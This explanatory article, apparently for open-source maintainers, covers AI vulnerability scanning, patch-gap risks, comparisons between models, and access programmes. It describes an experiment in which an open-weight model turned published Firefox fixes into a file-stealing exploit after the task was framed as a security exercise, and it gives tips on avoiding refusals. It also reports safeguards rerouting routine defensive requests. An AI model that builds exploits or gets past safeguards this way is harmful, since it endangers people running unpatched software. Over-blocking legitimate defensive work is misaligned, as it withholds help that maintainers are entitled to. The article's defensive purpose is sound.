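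Good reports still take time to deal with. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports for Infosecurity Magazine that a later VulnCheck review of Anthropic's ledger found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. On these figures, only about 4% of the reported flaws had a fix. In the review itself, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck says this looks like "a staggering failure".

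However, the figure of 217 is too low. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 flaws that maintainers had patched by 2 November, about 12% of the 5,087 reported to 680 projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a comparison of the two counts by a German site about AI, explains that the 217 are those of the 629 marked "fixed" in the ledger. The others probably lack that status because Anthropic hasn't yet published their details.

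The dashboard has been running since May, so its numbers can be compared over time. A May post on the site of the security project Openwall (2026) quotes the early figures.

| Date | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 (6%) | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 (12%) | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Maintainers patched about 100 a month over this period. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more.

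Many of these may never need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its findings to maintainers without outside review, partly because some maintainers had asked for everything. It warns that some of these may be false positives. Other reports describe real bugs that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix, for example because they affect rarely reachable code.

VulnCheck also makes the trend look worse than it was. The dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 to 629, between the updates VulnCheck used, but VulnCheck says Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November. Anthropic defines duplicates as repeats among its own findings, so their growing number isn't a sign, as VulnCheck takes it to be, that other people are finding the bugs while Anthropic delays reporting them. The 18 flaws patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence of that.

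The figures don't show why so many flaws remain unpatched. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports, or 71%, so the reports are mostly reaching someone. Some bugs may be hard to fix, and some maintainers may be too busy or may disagree that the bug matters. More than half of the reports entered the ledger after VulnCheck's September review, so many are recent. The ledger also covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco have found and fixed in their own products through Project Glasswing. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

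Some of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check its findings. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed about 94% of those they reviewed, but only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers after such a review. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". A lone maintainer who finds candidates faster than they can check and fix them will have the same problem on a smaller scale.

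KIberblick, which runs its own AI search for flaws in open-source projects, reports a much higher repair rate. It has sent 120 findings to 15 projects, an average of eight each, which is close to Anthropic's average of about seven and a half. It says the projects have fixed 80% of them, and puts the difference down to checking every finding and including reproducible proof. The sample is small and self-reported, and the projects may have had more time or easier bugs, but the result gives some reason to think that careful checking leads to more fixes.

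### What an attacker can learn from a fix

A finished patch creates a new risk during the patch gap, the time before users have the fix. If the music library's new code rejects titles over 64 bytes, anyone who reads it can guess that the old version mishandles longer ones. Working backwards from a fix to an attack used to take expertise and time, so few attackers could do it before most users had updated.

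Ament and colleagues, at the research organisation Epoch AI, attacked Firefox to test how far a model could now do this work alone. They gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 a recent Firefox release, some simple tools and the information public on the day of the release. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the researchers told the model in the first prompt to look for fixes that weren't yet in the stable version. After that, the model worked without help on building a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer.

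The model succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The fastest success took about 12 hours. The researchers described the task to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

Mozilla publishes security fixes as ordinary-looking improvements, without saying what they repair, but the model still identified them. Maintainers therefore can't rely on a vague commit message to hide a security fix, although they have no reason to advertise one either.

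For the most recent releases, the published fixes were not enough. The model also needed an unpublished flaw, which it found again in every attempt. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, but they didn't show that it stops them.

A browser is a difficult target because it has several layers of defence. Many smaller programs have no sandbox, so a single published fix could reveal everything an attacker needs. But an attacker who works out a flaw in a small library still has to find a program that passes untrusted input to it. The experiment also doesn't show how often real attackers do this. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs it had traced to Anthropic's findings, though attacks can go unnoticed.

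At least some people are watching small projects closely. In August, according to KIberblick, a maintainer in the OCaml programming language community proposed a security fix in public, and somebody scanned it ten minutes later. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can build exploits from public clues about a flaw. This weakens embargoes, in which everyone who knows about a flaw agrees to keep quiet until a set date. Madhavapeddy proposes patching and releasing faster.

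Keeping all the source code private would not remove the risk. Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic has shown Mythos working out fixes in Windows from the compiled program alone. They haven't tested open-weight models on this, but they expect those models to improve.

### How Mozilla is shortening the gap

AI bug hunting makes the patch gap more important, because each fix gives attackers another clue. Firefox 159 alone included 167 security patches, according to *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) summarises Holley's post on how Mozilla was dealing with the problem. Since February, Mozilla had shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, and it had seen signs that GLM 5.3 could exploit some of the bugs that stronger models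 had found.

Mozilla has halved the time between main Firefox versions and now releases an update every week. The six releases that Epoch AI attacked were current for about a week on average, which is much better than a month but still several times longer than the model needed. Mozilla can't easily release updates much faster, because a browser needs a few days of testing before release, and some users are slow to install updates anyway.

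Mozilla has also gone back to withholding regression tests until the fix ships. A regression test checks that an old bug hasn't returned, and the easiest way to write one is to reuse the test case. Publishing it with the patch would give an attacker a working way to trigger the bug.

Mozilla next wants to schedule fixes for the different layers of defence so that their patch gaps don't overlap. An attacker usually needs a sandbox escape as well as a first flaw, so they could then learn only part of the attack from public code and would have to find the rest. Mozilla hasn't given a date for this, and says it doesn't want the new schedule to slow down repairs.

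### Repair in a small project

A small project can adopt several of the same practices. The simplest is to write security fixes in a private branch or a private copy of the repository and publish the code only when the release is ready. GitHub, for example, lets a maintainer attach a private copy of the code to an unpublished security advisory. The project's automatic tests may not run there, so the maintainer may have to run them on their own machine. The test case should stay private for a few weeks after the release and then go into the public test suite.

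It also helps to make releases easy before the first scan starts. A maintainer can time a practice release that changes nothing important. If it takes a whole weekend, automating the release process is probably more useful than another fifty runs of the agent. A security release should contain as little as possible besides the fix, because users are more likely to install an update quickly if they don't expect it to break anything. Mozilla shipped some of its April fixes in small updates such as 149.0.2 rather than holding them all for the next main version.

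If a project still supports an older version, it should release the fix for that version too, because attackers can learn from a fix published only for the new version how to attack everyone on the old one. Mozilla released updates for its long-term versions of Firefox on the same day as Firefox 159. A maintainer without time to do this should say clearly that the old version no longer gets fixes.

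For a library, the gap continues after the release because the programs that include it have to ship their own updates. The maintainer could privately warn the developers of a few of the largest programs a day or two before the release. But each additional person who knows increases the chance of a leak, so this is worth doing only for serious flaws.

Batching means collecting several fixes and releasing them together, for example once a month. It saves work for the maintainer and for everyone who installs the updates. It suits less serious bugs that are still private. A fix should go out as soon as it is ready if any stranger can exploit the flaw or if the bug is already public.

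Batching fixes can be dangerous when an attacker can combine two flaws. Suppose a web application has one bug that lets a visitor log in as an administrator and another that lets administrators run commands on the server. If the maintainer publishes both fixes at once, an attacker can use them to take over any server that hasn't updated. Ament and colleagues advise against patching such flaws together. The maintainer could fix the login first, because strangers can reach it, and release the second fix once most sites have updated. This leaves the second bug in place for longer, so staggering the fixes makes sense only if the first one keeps strangers from reaching the second bug.

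Finally, a project should limit its scanning to what it can fix. If each bug takes six hours from the duplicate check to the release, a maintainer with three hours a week can fix one every two weeks. If a weekend of scanning finds thirty bugs, the last fix will come out more than a year later. By then, the surrounding code may have changed, and other people may have reported or exploited the same flaw.

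The maintainer could instead start with the most exposed files and pause whenever four confirmed bugs are waiting, which is already two months of work. For most small projects, this order should turn up many of the worst bugs early. Pausing also keeps the list of unfixed flaws short, so anyone who steals it learns of fewer ways to attack. The drawback is that bugs not yet found can be just as dangerous as known ones, and a full scan would show which to fix first. A project with many files that strangers can reach might therefore scan all of those before repairing anything but the most serious bugs.

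When a serious bug can't wait for a proper repair, the maintainer can sometimes switch off the feature that contains it. If hardly anyone uses the comment field in the music library, a release that ignores comments might take an hour to prepare. Users would lose little while the maintainer writes a better patch.

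## How much the results depend on the model

Most developers who read Mozilla's advice in May had no access to Mythos Preview. Whether a maintainer should build a harness now or wait depends on whether Mozilla's results came mainly from that model or from the harness. If they came mainly from the model, a harness built around a weaker one might find very little.

Mozilla credited both, and Grinstead's offhand estimate was an even split.

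### What Mozilla found with other models

Mozilla's harness was finding serious bugs with Claude Opus 4.6 before Mythos Preview arrived. Even in April, when Mozilla had the stronger Mythos Preview, other models in the same pipeline found about 37 of the security bugs Mozilla fixed, more than it fixed from all sources in any month of 2025. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6, without Mozilla's pipeline, to find its 22 Firefox vulnerabilities.

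So a project doesn't need the strongest model to find real bugs. The harness's contribution is less clear. Mozilla's disappointing trials with GPT-4 used an older model and no harness, so the improvement since then could come from either the newer model or the harness.

Zhao and colleagues' tests of AnyPoC are better evidence because they changed the harness and kept the model the same. The more elaborate harness confirmed somewhat more real bugs and eliminated most of the false positives. But the agents in those tests were checking existing reports, and a harness might make more or less difference when agents search for bugs themselves.

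### The comparison Mozilla didn't publish

flyingpenguin's *Could Mozilla Security Hot Air Fill Mythos Sails?*, a blog post that grew out of a comment for The Register, makes the critics' case at length. Its main complaint is that Mozilla named two causes and then credited 271 bugs to one of them. Mozilla published no matching figure for Opus 4.6, so nobody outside can tell how many of the 271 the older model would also have found.

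This is a fair criticism, but some of the post's other arguments are weaker. The engineers' remark that swapping models is trivial doesn't show that the pipeline matters more than the model, as the post suggests, because a better model can still improve the results even if it's easy to swap in. The post also argues that three claims can't all be true: that Mozilla's earlier security work was rigorous, that 271 bugs survived it, and that finding them required Mythos Preview. But rigorous fuzzing can leave many bugs that fuzzers are bad at finding, and Holley had already said that elite human researchers could have found them all.

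flyingpenguin proposes running Mythos Preview and the existing tools on the same code, then publishing which bugs each found and where they overlapped. That would show what the model adds to fuzzing. To separate the model from the harness, Mozilla would need at least four scans. The numbers of bugs in this example are invented:

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with a short prompt | 10 | 20 |
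| Mozilla's full pipeline | 30 | 60 |

Here the better model doubles the number of bugs found and the better harness triples it. Together they add 50 bugs. If Mozilla had changed the model first, the model would have added 10 of the 50, or 20%. If it had changed the harness first, the model would have added 30, or 60%. Because each improvement makes the other more valuable, splitting the credit evenly has no clear meaning. A maintainer can ignore that question and look at the left-hand column, which shows how much a harness helps with a model they can get.

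For a fair comparison, all four scans would have to cover the same files in the same version of Firefox, with no fixes in between. But Mozilla used Opus 4.6 first and fixed what it found, so Mythos Preview searched code that had already lost some of its easier bugs. That makes the newer model's total look smaller than it should. Mozilla may also have given Mythos Preview many more runs, which would make its total look larger.

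The scans should also cost the same. Mythos Preview was expensive, and a cheaper model could make several attempts for the price of one. Each scan would need repeating, since two runs with the same model and prompt can give different results. The people checking the findings shouldn't know which model produced them. Mozilla could still run this comparison on the January version of Firefox, which contains hundreds of bugs it now knows about.

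### Different models on the same code

Anthropic has published a comparison that comes closer. Carlini and colleagues regularly test Anthropic's models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes such projects. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a test program passes input to the project's code. The researchers grade the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, where the model takes complete control of what the program does next.

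Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 250 and 275. The older models reached tier 3 once each, while Mythos Preview caused a few crashes in tiers 3 and 4 and ten in tier 5.

The stronger model therefore caused a little over twice as many crashes. With about seven entry points per project, one pass over an average project would give 0.6 crashes with Mythos Preview and about 0.26 with either older model. Maintainers without access to Mythos Preview are at a real disadvantage, but the older models' results are still much better than finding nothing. Sonnet 4.6 also did about as well as Opus 4.6, which is encouraging because Anthropic charges less for its Sonnet models.

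The gap might be different in a typical small project. Years of fuzzing have removed many of the easy crashes from the projects in OSS-Fuzz, so less-tested code may have more bugs that a weaker model can find. The agent also gets ready-made entry points, which saves it some work it would have to do elsewhere. Each model had only one run per entry point, so the results don't show how much a second or third run would have helped the older models.

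XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available. Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws in websites when both models had only the source code. XBOW still thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes because it cost much less to run.

### Why exploits exaggerate the difference

The gap looks far wider when models have to build exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned its own Firefox findings into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In another 29 attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values the processor is working on. Gaining that control is often a large part of building an exploit. The 181 successful attempts can include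 several exploits for the same flaw.

ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, gave a similar result. Mythos Preview took full control with 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so with one or two.

A model can be about twice as good at causing crashes and ninety times as good at building exploits because an exploit takes many more steps. Suppose an older model gets each step right 80% of the time and a newer one 97%. If finding a bug takes four steps in a row, their chances of success are:

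0.80^4 ≈ 41% and 0.97^4 ≈ 89%

The newer model is about twice as likely to succeed. If an exploit takes twenty steps, the chances are:

0.80^20 ≈ 1% and 0.97^20 ≈ 54%

Now the newer model is almost fifty times as likely to succeed. Real agents can retry failed steps, so their chances don't multiply this neatly, but long tasks still tend to magnify small differences in reliability.

A maintainer usually needs only the short task, because they can fix a confirmed crash without building an exploit. Exploit scores are more useful for judging what attackers can do, and therefore how quickly a project needs to release its fixes.

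The same caution applies to OpenAI's results from November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built the 948 working exploits. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had built 166 with the same research harness. This compares two models using one harness, which Mozilla's post doesn't do, but it measures exploits, so the newer model's lead at finding bugs may be smaller than the nearly sixfold difference suggests.

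OpenAI also built an elaborate harness, even though it was using one of the strongest models available. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a pipeline in which scout and analyst agents find flaws, and later stages validate them, assess whether an attacker could exploit them, and write patches. The run that produced patches for 948 flaws cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 a flaw.

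### Whether small models can find the same bugs

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws, made the strongest claim for cheap models. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE published *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos: The Jagged Frontier*, which tested eight other models on two of the flaws that Anthropic had described: the FreeBSD flaw with the missing stack canary and the 27-year-old TCP bug in OpenBSD. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD bug, and another, Kimi K2, partly explained it.

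AISLE's results do not prove that Anthropic had exaggerated, though some commentators said they did. AISLE had given the models the relevant piece of code, with background and hints, whereas finding a flaw in a whole operating system means first working out which of its many thousands of functions to suspect. For the OpenBSD bug, AISLE told the models to consider what happens when the sequence numbers wrap around, which nearly gives away the answer. It also asked them only to describe how an attack might work, not to build one.

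AISLE answers that the harness can do that part. Software can split the code into small pieces, add the context each piece needs, and give them to a cheap model one at a time. AISLE later used this approach to find the FreeBSD flaw again with models as small as GPT-5.4 nano. It didn't report the same success with the OpenBSD bug.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tried an experiment closer to Anthropic's. It ran several models in Claude Code, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in the files that contained the two flaws. None correctly identified either flaw in any trial. They still mostly failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

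AISLE replied that critics were confusing its small experiments with its real product. Its full system had found six more flaws in the data-transfer program curl after a scan with Mythos Preview, and each received a CVE. This is good evidence that a strong harness can find bugs that a strong model missed. It doesn't show that the harness would do as well with a small model, because AISLE itself distinguished its small-model experiments from its product. Both companies also have something to sell, though Semgrep's result would have been just as publishable if the models had succeeded.

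Both experiments gave Mythos Preview an advantage by using flaws that it had already found and that other people and tools had missed for years. A model that finds different bugs would score badly on both experiments and still be useful. Opus 4.6, for example, failed Semgrep's test but had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. A fairer test would also include flaws that other models had found first.

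A model's ability to recognise a bug in a chosen piece of code is also little evidence of how many false positives it would produce. Suppose the 40-file library has 400 functions and one of them has a serious bug. A cheap model that spots the bug but also flags 5% of the sound functions would give the maintainer one real finding and about twenty false ones. The security researcher known as LiveOverflow found that small models could discover the same flaws as large ones if they had several attempts, but didn't measure how many false findings the small models also produced.

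A maintainer can still use a cheap model if a stronger one checks the flaws it suspects. At the $3.20 a run estimated earlier for Opus 5.5, checking all 21 suspected flaws would cost about $67. This approach suits small projects, which can afford to run the cheap model on every function and so don't have to choose where to search. It should work better for obvious mistakes, such as a missing length check, than for a flaw like the OpenBSD one, which depends on several conditions in different parts of the code.

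### What later models can do

Models have improved a lot since these arguments in the spring. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, measures this by having agents attack simulated company networks. An attack on one of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, which would have scored zero if only complete attacks counted.

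The restricted model did not lead on this test for long. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 also completed the attack 3 times out of 10 in AISI's May results. Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by then AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded 6 times out of 10. This version also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had done. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance.

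By December, AISI had moved on to a much harder network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no route its designers left open on purpose. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Breaking into a network is a different task from searching source code, so these results are only a rough guide for maintainers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is closer to their needs, because part of it tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular is a company that tests AI models for security risks. On that part, the two models' success rates were:

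| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the difficulty ratings may not match how difficult the tasks are for models. Even so, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol at every level except the highest.

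AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the December test. The same models may refuse some of the work when used through an ordinary account, so maintainers may not get these results.

Open-weight models are improving too. GLM 5.3 built attacks from published Firefox fixes, and some of those attacks also needed an unpublished flaw, which the model found itself. By the autumn, a model anyone could download was able to find an unfixed flaw in one of the best-defended programs in the world.

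The spring comparisons now seem to understate what a maintainer can find, because several models stronger than Opus 4.6 have gone on general sale since then. Where those models' safeguards allow the work, a simple harness should find more flaws now than when Mozilla gave its advice.

### What 81 more Firefox bugs imply

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws. The model found 81 high-rated flaws in Firefox, a useful check on how thorough Mozilla's scanning had been. Bot Mutiny adds that the model showed 30 known issues to be more severe than people had thought.

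A rough calculation shows how much one scan can miss. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs from its first evaluation of Mythos Preview as high. If all 81 of the new flaws were already in the code then, the evaluation found at most 180 of 261 high-rated flaws, or 69%. If half of the 81 came from newer code, the maximum rises to about 82%. Either way, the true share must be lower, because Mozilla found other bugs between April and November, and others presumably remain undiscovered.

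Mythos Preview may have been capable of finding the rest. Mozilla had pointed it at selected files and functions, which may not have included the code with those flaws. GPT-6 Cyber was also half a year newer and came with OpenAI's own harness. A clean result from one model in one harness is therefore weak evidence that a project's code has no serious flaws left.

### When to use more than one model

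Grinstead's advice to run more than one model helps only if the models miss different bugs. Suppose a library has ten bugs and a model can find six of them, with a 50% chance of finding each one in a full scan. Four scans with that model would find about 5.6 bugs on average. Suppose a second model can also find six, with the same chance for each, but the first model can find only three of those. Two scans with each model would then find about 7.3 bugs on average. If both models could find only the same six, switching between them would make no difference.

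Using two models also gives a maintainer a way to estimate how many bugs remain. Both have to scan the same version before anyone fixes anything. Suppose the first model finds 12 bugs and the second finds 8, with 6 in common. The second model found half of the first one's bugs, so it probably finds about half of all the bugs, and its 8 suggest a total of about 16. The two models have found 14 of those between them, which leaves about two. In general:

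estimated total = (bugs found by the first × bugs found by the second) ÷ bugs found by both

If the two had only 2 bugs in common, the estimate would be 48, with 30 still to find. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting the marked ones in a second catch.

For bugs, the estimate is usually too low because some are easy and both models will find them. It also misses flaws that are hard for every model. The estimate is unreliable when the numbers are very small, and a carefully written library may have only one or two bugs to find. Still, little overlap between the models' findings is a good reason to keep looking.

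For a small project, the order of spending matters more than the number of models. It makes sense to scan the most exposed files once with a model the maintainer can afford and fix what it finds. The next scan can use a model from another company. Reusing the first model makes more sense if the second would need a new harness or if its safeguards keep blocking the work. When a much stronger model comes out, the maintainer should rescan the exposed files, including those in which earlier models found nothing.

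## Models and support open to projects without Mythos

Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in early April 2026. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations, and companies and nonprofits whose code many others rely on. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

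Some open-source projects could get access through Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that pays for security work. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the foundation's chief executive, Zemlin (2026), wrote that the programme would give maintainers these tools for free. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the whole programme. It also donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

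Anthropic restricted the model because attackers could use it as easily as defenders could. In June it wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted defenders to fix what they could before then.

An obvious objection to limiting access to Mythos is that it favours large organisations. A bank has staff who can meet Anthropic's security requirements, but a volunteer who maintains a library used in the bank's software may be unable to meet them. Zemlin warned against access "concentrated in the hands of the few with the cash and the headcount". OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) made a similar argument, although OpenAI also keeps its strongest security models for approved customers. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of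 thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Starting with the most widely used code was a reasonable way to protect the most people quickly, but it left most small projects to make do with other models.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

A public model of this class soon became available. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June. Existing Mythos users got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

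Soon afterwards, the US government used export-control rules to order Anthropic to suspend all access to both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 3 July, and Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. The suspension is a good reason for a project to make sure its harness can still run on another company's model.

In December 2026, three groups of models remain restricted:

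- **Anthropic:** Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 are available only to vetted users. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model.
- **OpenAI:** GPT-6 Cyber requires its own approval, which OpenAI gives only to organisations already in its highest access tier.
- **Google:** In July, Google limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to a small set of governments and trusted partners, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

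The biggest change for small projects is that individual open-source maintainers can now apply to use Mythos.

### What an ordinary account allows

A maintainer may not need to apply. An October version of Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said anyone could use the generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code, but warned that safeguards might interrupt exploit validation. The current page mentions reviewing code, patching known issues and triaging alerts, but no longer lists finding vulnerabilities. It also says maintainers don't need special access for everyday secure development.

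Mozilla's method is close to this line because it combines code review with building an input that crashes the program, which can look like the start of an attack. A maintainer can reduce the risk of a refusal by stating that the code is their own and asking for a minimal crash rather than a working exploit. Running the agent on a planted bug first will show whether the safeguards block the work.

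Fable 5.2 has a less visible problem, since its safeguards pass many security questions to a weaker model. Anthropic said when it released Fable 5 that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the model had rerouted routine defensive tasks in early tests. Both accounts can be true, because most sessions don't involve security. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) later described how Anthropic sorts security requests into those it allows, monitors or blocks. A maintainer should check which model examined a file before concluding that Fable 5.2 found nothing in it.

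OpenAI allows threat modelling, secure code review and patching under its standard safeguards, which also apply to GPT-6.2 Astra. It's less clear how Gemini 4 treats such requests. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* describes a security agent that finds flaws and tries to exploit them to check that they are real, but in August the agent offered only older Gemini models.

### Getting verified access

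Anthropic's verification programme has three tiers, and individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. That tier covers vulnerability triage and validation, which is most of what a maintainer needs. The higher tiers are for organisations and also cover work such as exploit development and attacks on critical infrastructure.

To apply, a maintainer needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a phone with a camera, in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. They choose individual verification in Anthropic's online portal, describe their security work and accept the terms. Anthropic aims to answer within two days, and unsuccessful applicants can try again after seven days. Once an applicant is approved, access turns on automatically on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans.

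Even after approval, Pro subscribers have to buy usage credits to run Mythos. Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models combined. Anthropic also has to be able to retain session data to watch for misuse, and it normally keeps Mythos data for 30 days.

Under stricter security rules from 15 December, maintainers will need a login method that resists phishing, such as a hardware security key, and Defense Access will no longer accept API keys. Losing API keys complicates the usual precaution of giving the agent a separate key with a low spending limit. A maintainer could sign in to Claude Code with their subscription instead, but the isolated machine would then hold a login to their account. They should at least sign out after each batch of runs.

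Approved users may work on their own code. They may also look for flaws in other people's software if they do so independently and follow the programme's disclosure rules. A maintainer could therefore check a library their project depends on, but couldn't sell scans to clients without separate approval.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak Blue. Individual applicants must be at least 18. They must also share extended personal information, according to *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026). Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra for individual users. Reducing refusals on Astra requires Daybreak Red, which is for organisations. Daybreak is off by default, so users must switch it on after approval.

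For a maintainer whose scans keep hitting refusals, Anthropic's programme currently offers more, since it includes the company's strongest security model.

### Free subscriptions for maintainers

Anthropic gives approved maintainers six months of Claude Ultra through Claude for Open Source. Any one of these is enough to be considered:

- The applicant's projects have at least 500 dependent repositories, 100 dependent packages or 200,000 monthly downloads in total.
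- The applicant is a listed committer or maintainer of a recognised foundation or language project.
- Other people's public repositories have merged at least 100 of the applicant's pull requests (proposed code changes) in the past year.
- At least 20 outside contributors have had changes merged into one of the applicant's repositories in the past year.
- One of their repositories scores at least 0.4 on OpenSSF's measure of how critical a project is.

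These thresholds are lower than the original ones. In March, *Codex for Open Source* (Willison, 2026) listed them as 5,000 GitHub stars or a million monthly downloads from npm, the JavaScript package registry. Projects that miss every threshold may still qualify through a discretionary route if the open-source ecosystem depends on them.

Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions* also requires every applicant to be an adult with a GitHub account at least two years old and public open-source activity in the past 90 days. Anthropic plans to approve up to 10,000 people and contacts only those it accepts. Recipients can apply again afterwards if the programme is still open.

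Ultra is one of the plans that qualify for Defense Access, so a maintainer approved for both the Ultra subscription and Defense Access could presumably run Mythos 5.2 within the free allowance. Maintainers have 90 days to activate the subscription after receiving it. Because the six months run without a break, it makes sense to prepare the build script and test command before activating it.

OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source* offers six months of ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month according to Willison, and API credits for some projects. OpenAI asks core maintainers and people who run widely used public projects to apply. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold and invites others to explain why their project matters.

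The programme includes access to Codex Security, OpenAI's code scanner, which OpenAI grants case by case. Case-by-case approval presumably applies to the hosted service, because OpenAI said in June that maintainers could run Codex Security on code they own. OpenAI also offers the scanner as a plugin that keeps findings on the user's machine. Trilogy AI's *OpenAI Open-Sourced the Codex Security CLI* describes an open-source command-line version with the same scanner and a limit on estimated cost, though the maintainer still pays for the model. This version can also run in a project's automatic tests, giving maintainers a ready-made way to scan each patch.

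OpenAI also has a much larger fund. In September, it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), and aimed for the money to be used within six months. Open-source maintainers are among the priority groups, along with water utilities and community banks, but the programme began in the United States. Maintainers can apply through OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, though applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

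### Help with repairs

With a free subscription, a maintainer may find more bugs than they have time to fix. Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits, gives maintainers of selected projects six months of ChatGPT Pro and a week of an engineer's help. The engineer finds bugs, sorts out which are real and writes patches.

Trail of Bits lists 72 codebases and 2,055 issues. Its engineers have written patches for 679 of the issues, and maintainers have merged 472, enough to cover 23% of all the issues. That is about twice the share of flaws patched in Anthropic's ledger, although projects that applied for help may be more willing to accept fixes. Any project can apply, but few small projects are likely to get a place, since only 72 codebases are under review after more than five months.

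Google's free OSS-Fuzz service offers less personal but continuous support, and it now also proposes repairs for memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that the service passes each crash to CodeMender, an AI agent that looks for the cause and writes a patch. Automated tests check that the patch stops the crash without breaking anything else. Google's engineers also review the patches while the feature is in beta. Projects already in OSS-Fuzz don't need to change anything to receive patches, but Google withholds them from any project that restricts AI-written code.

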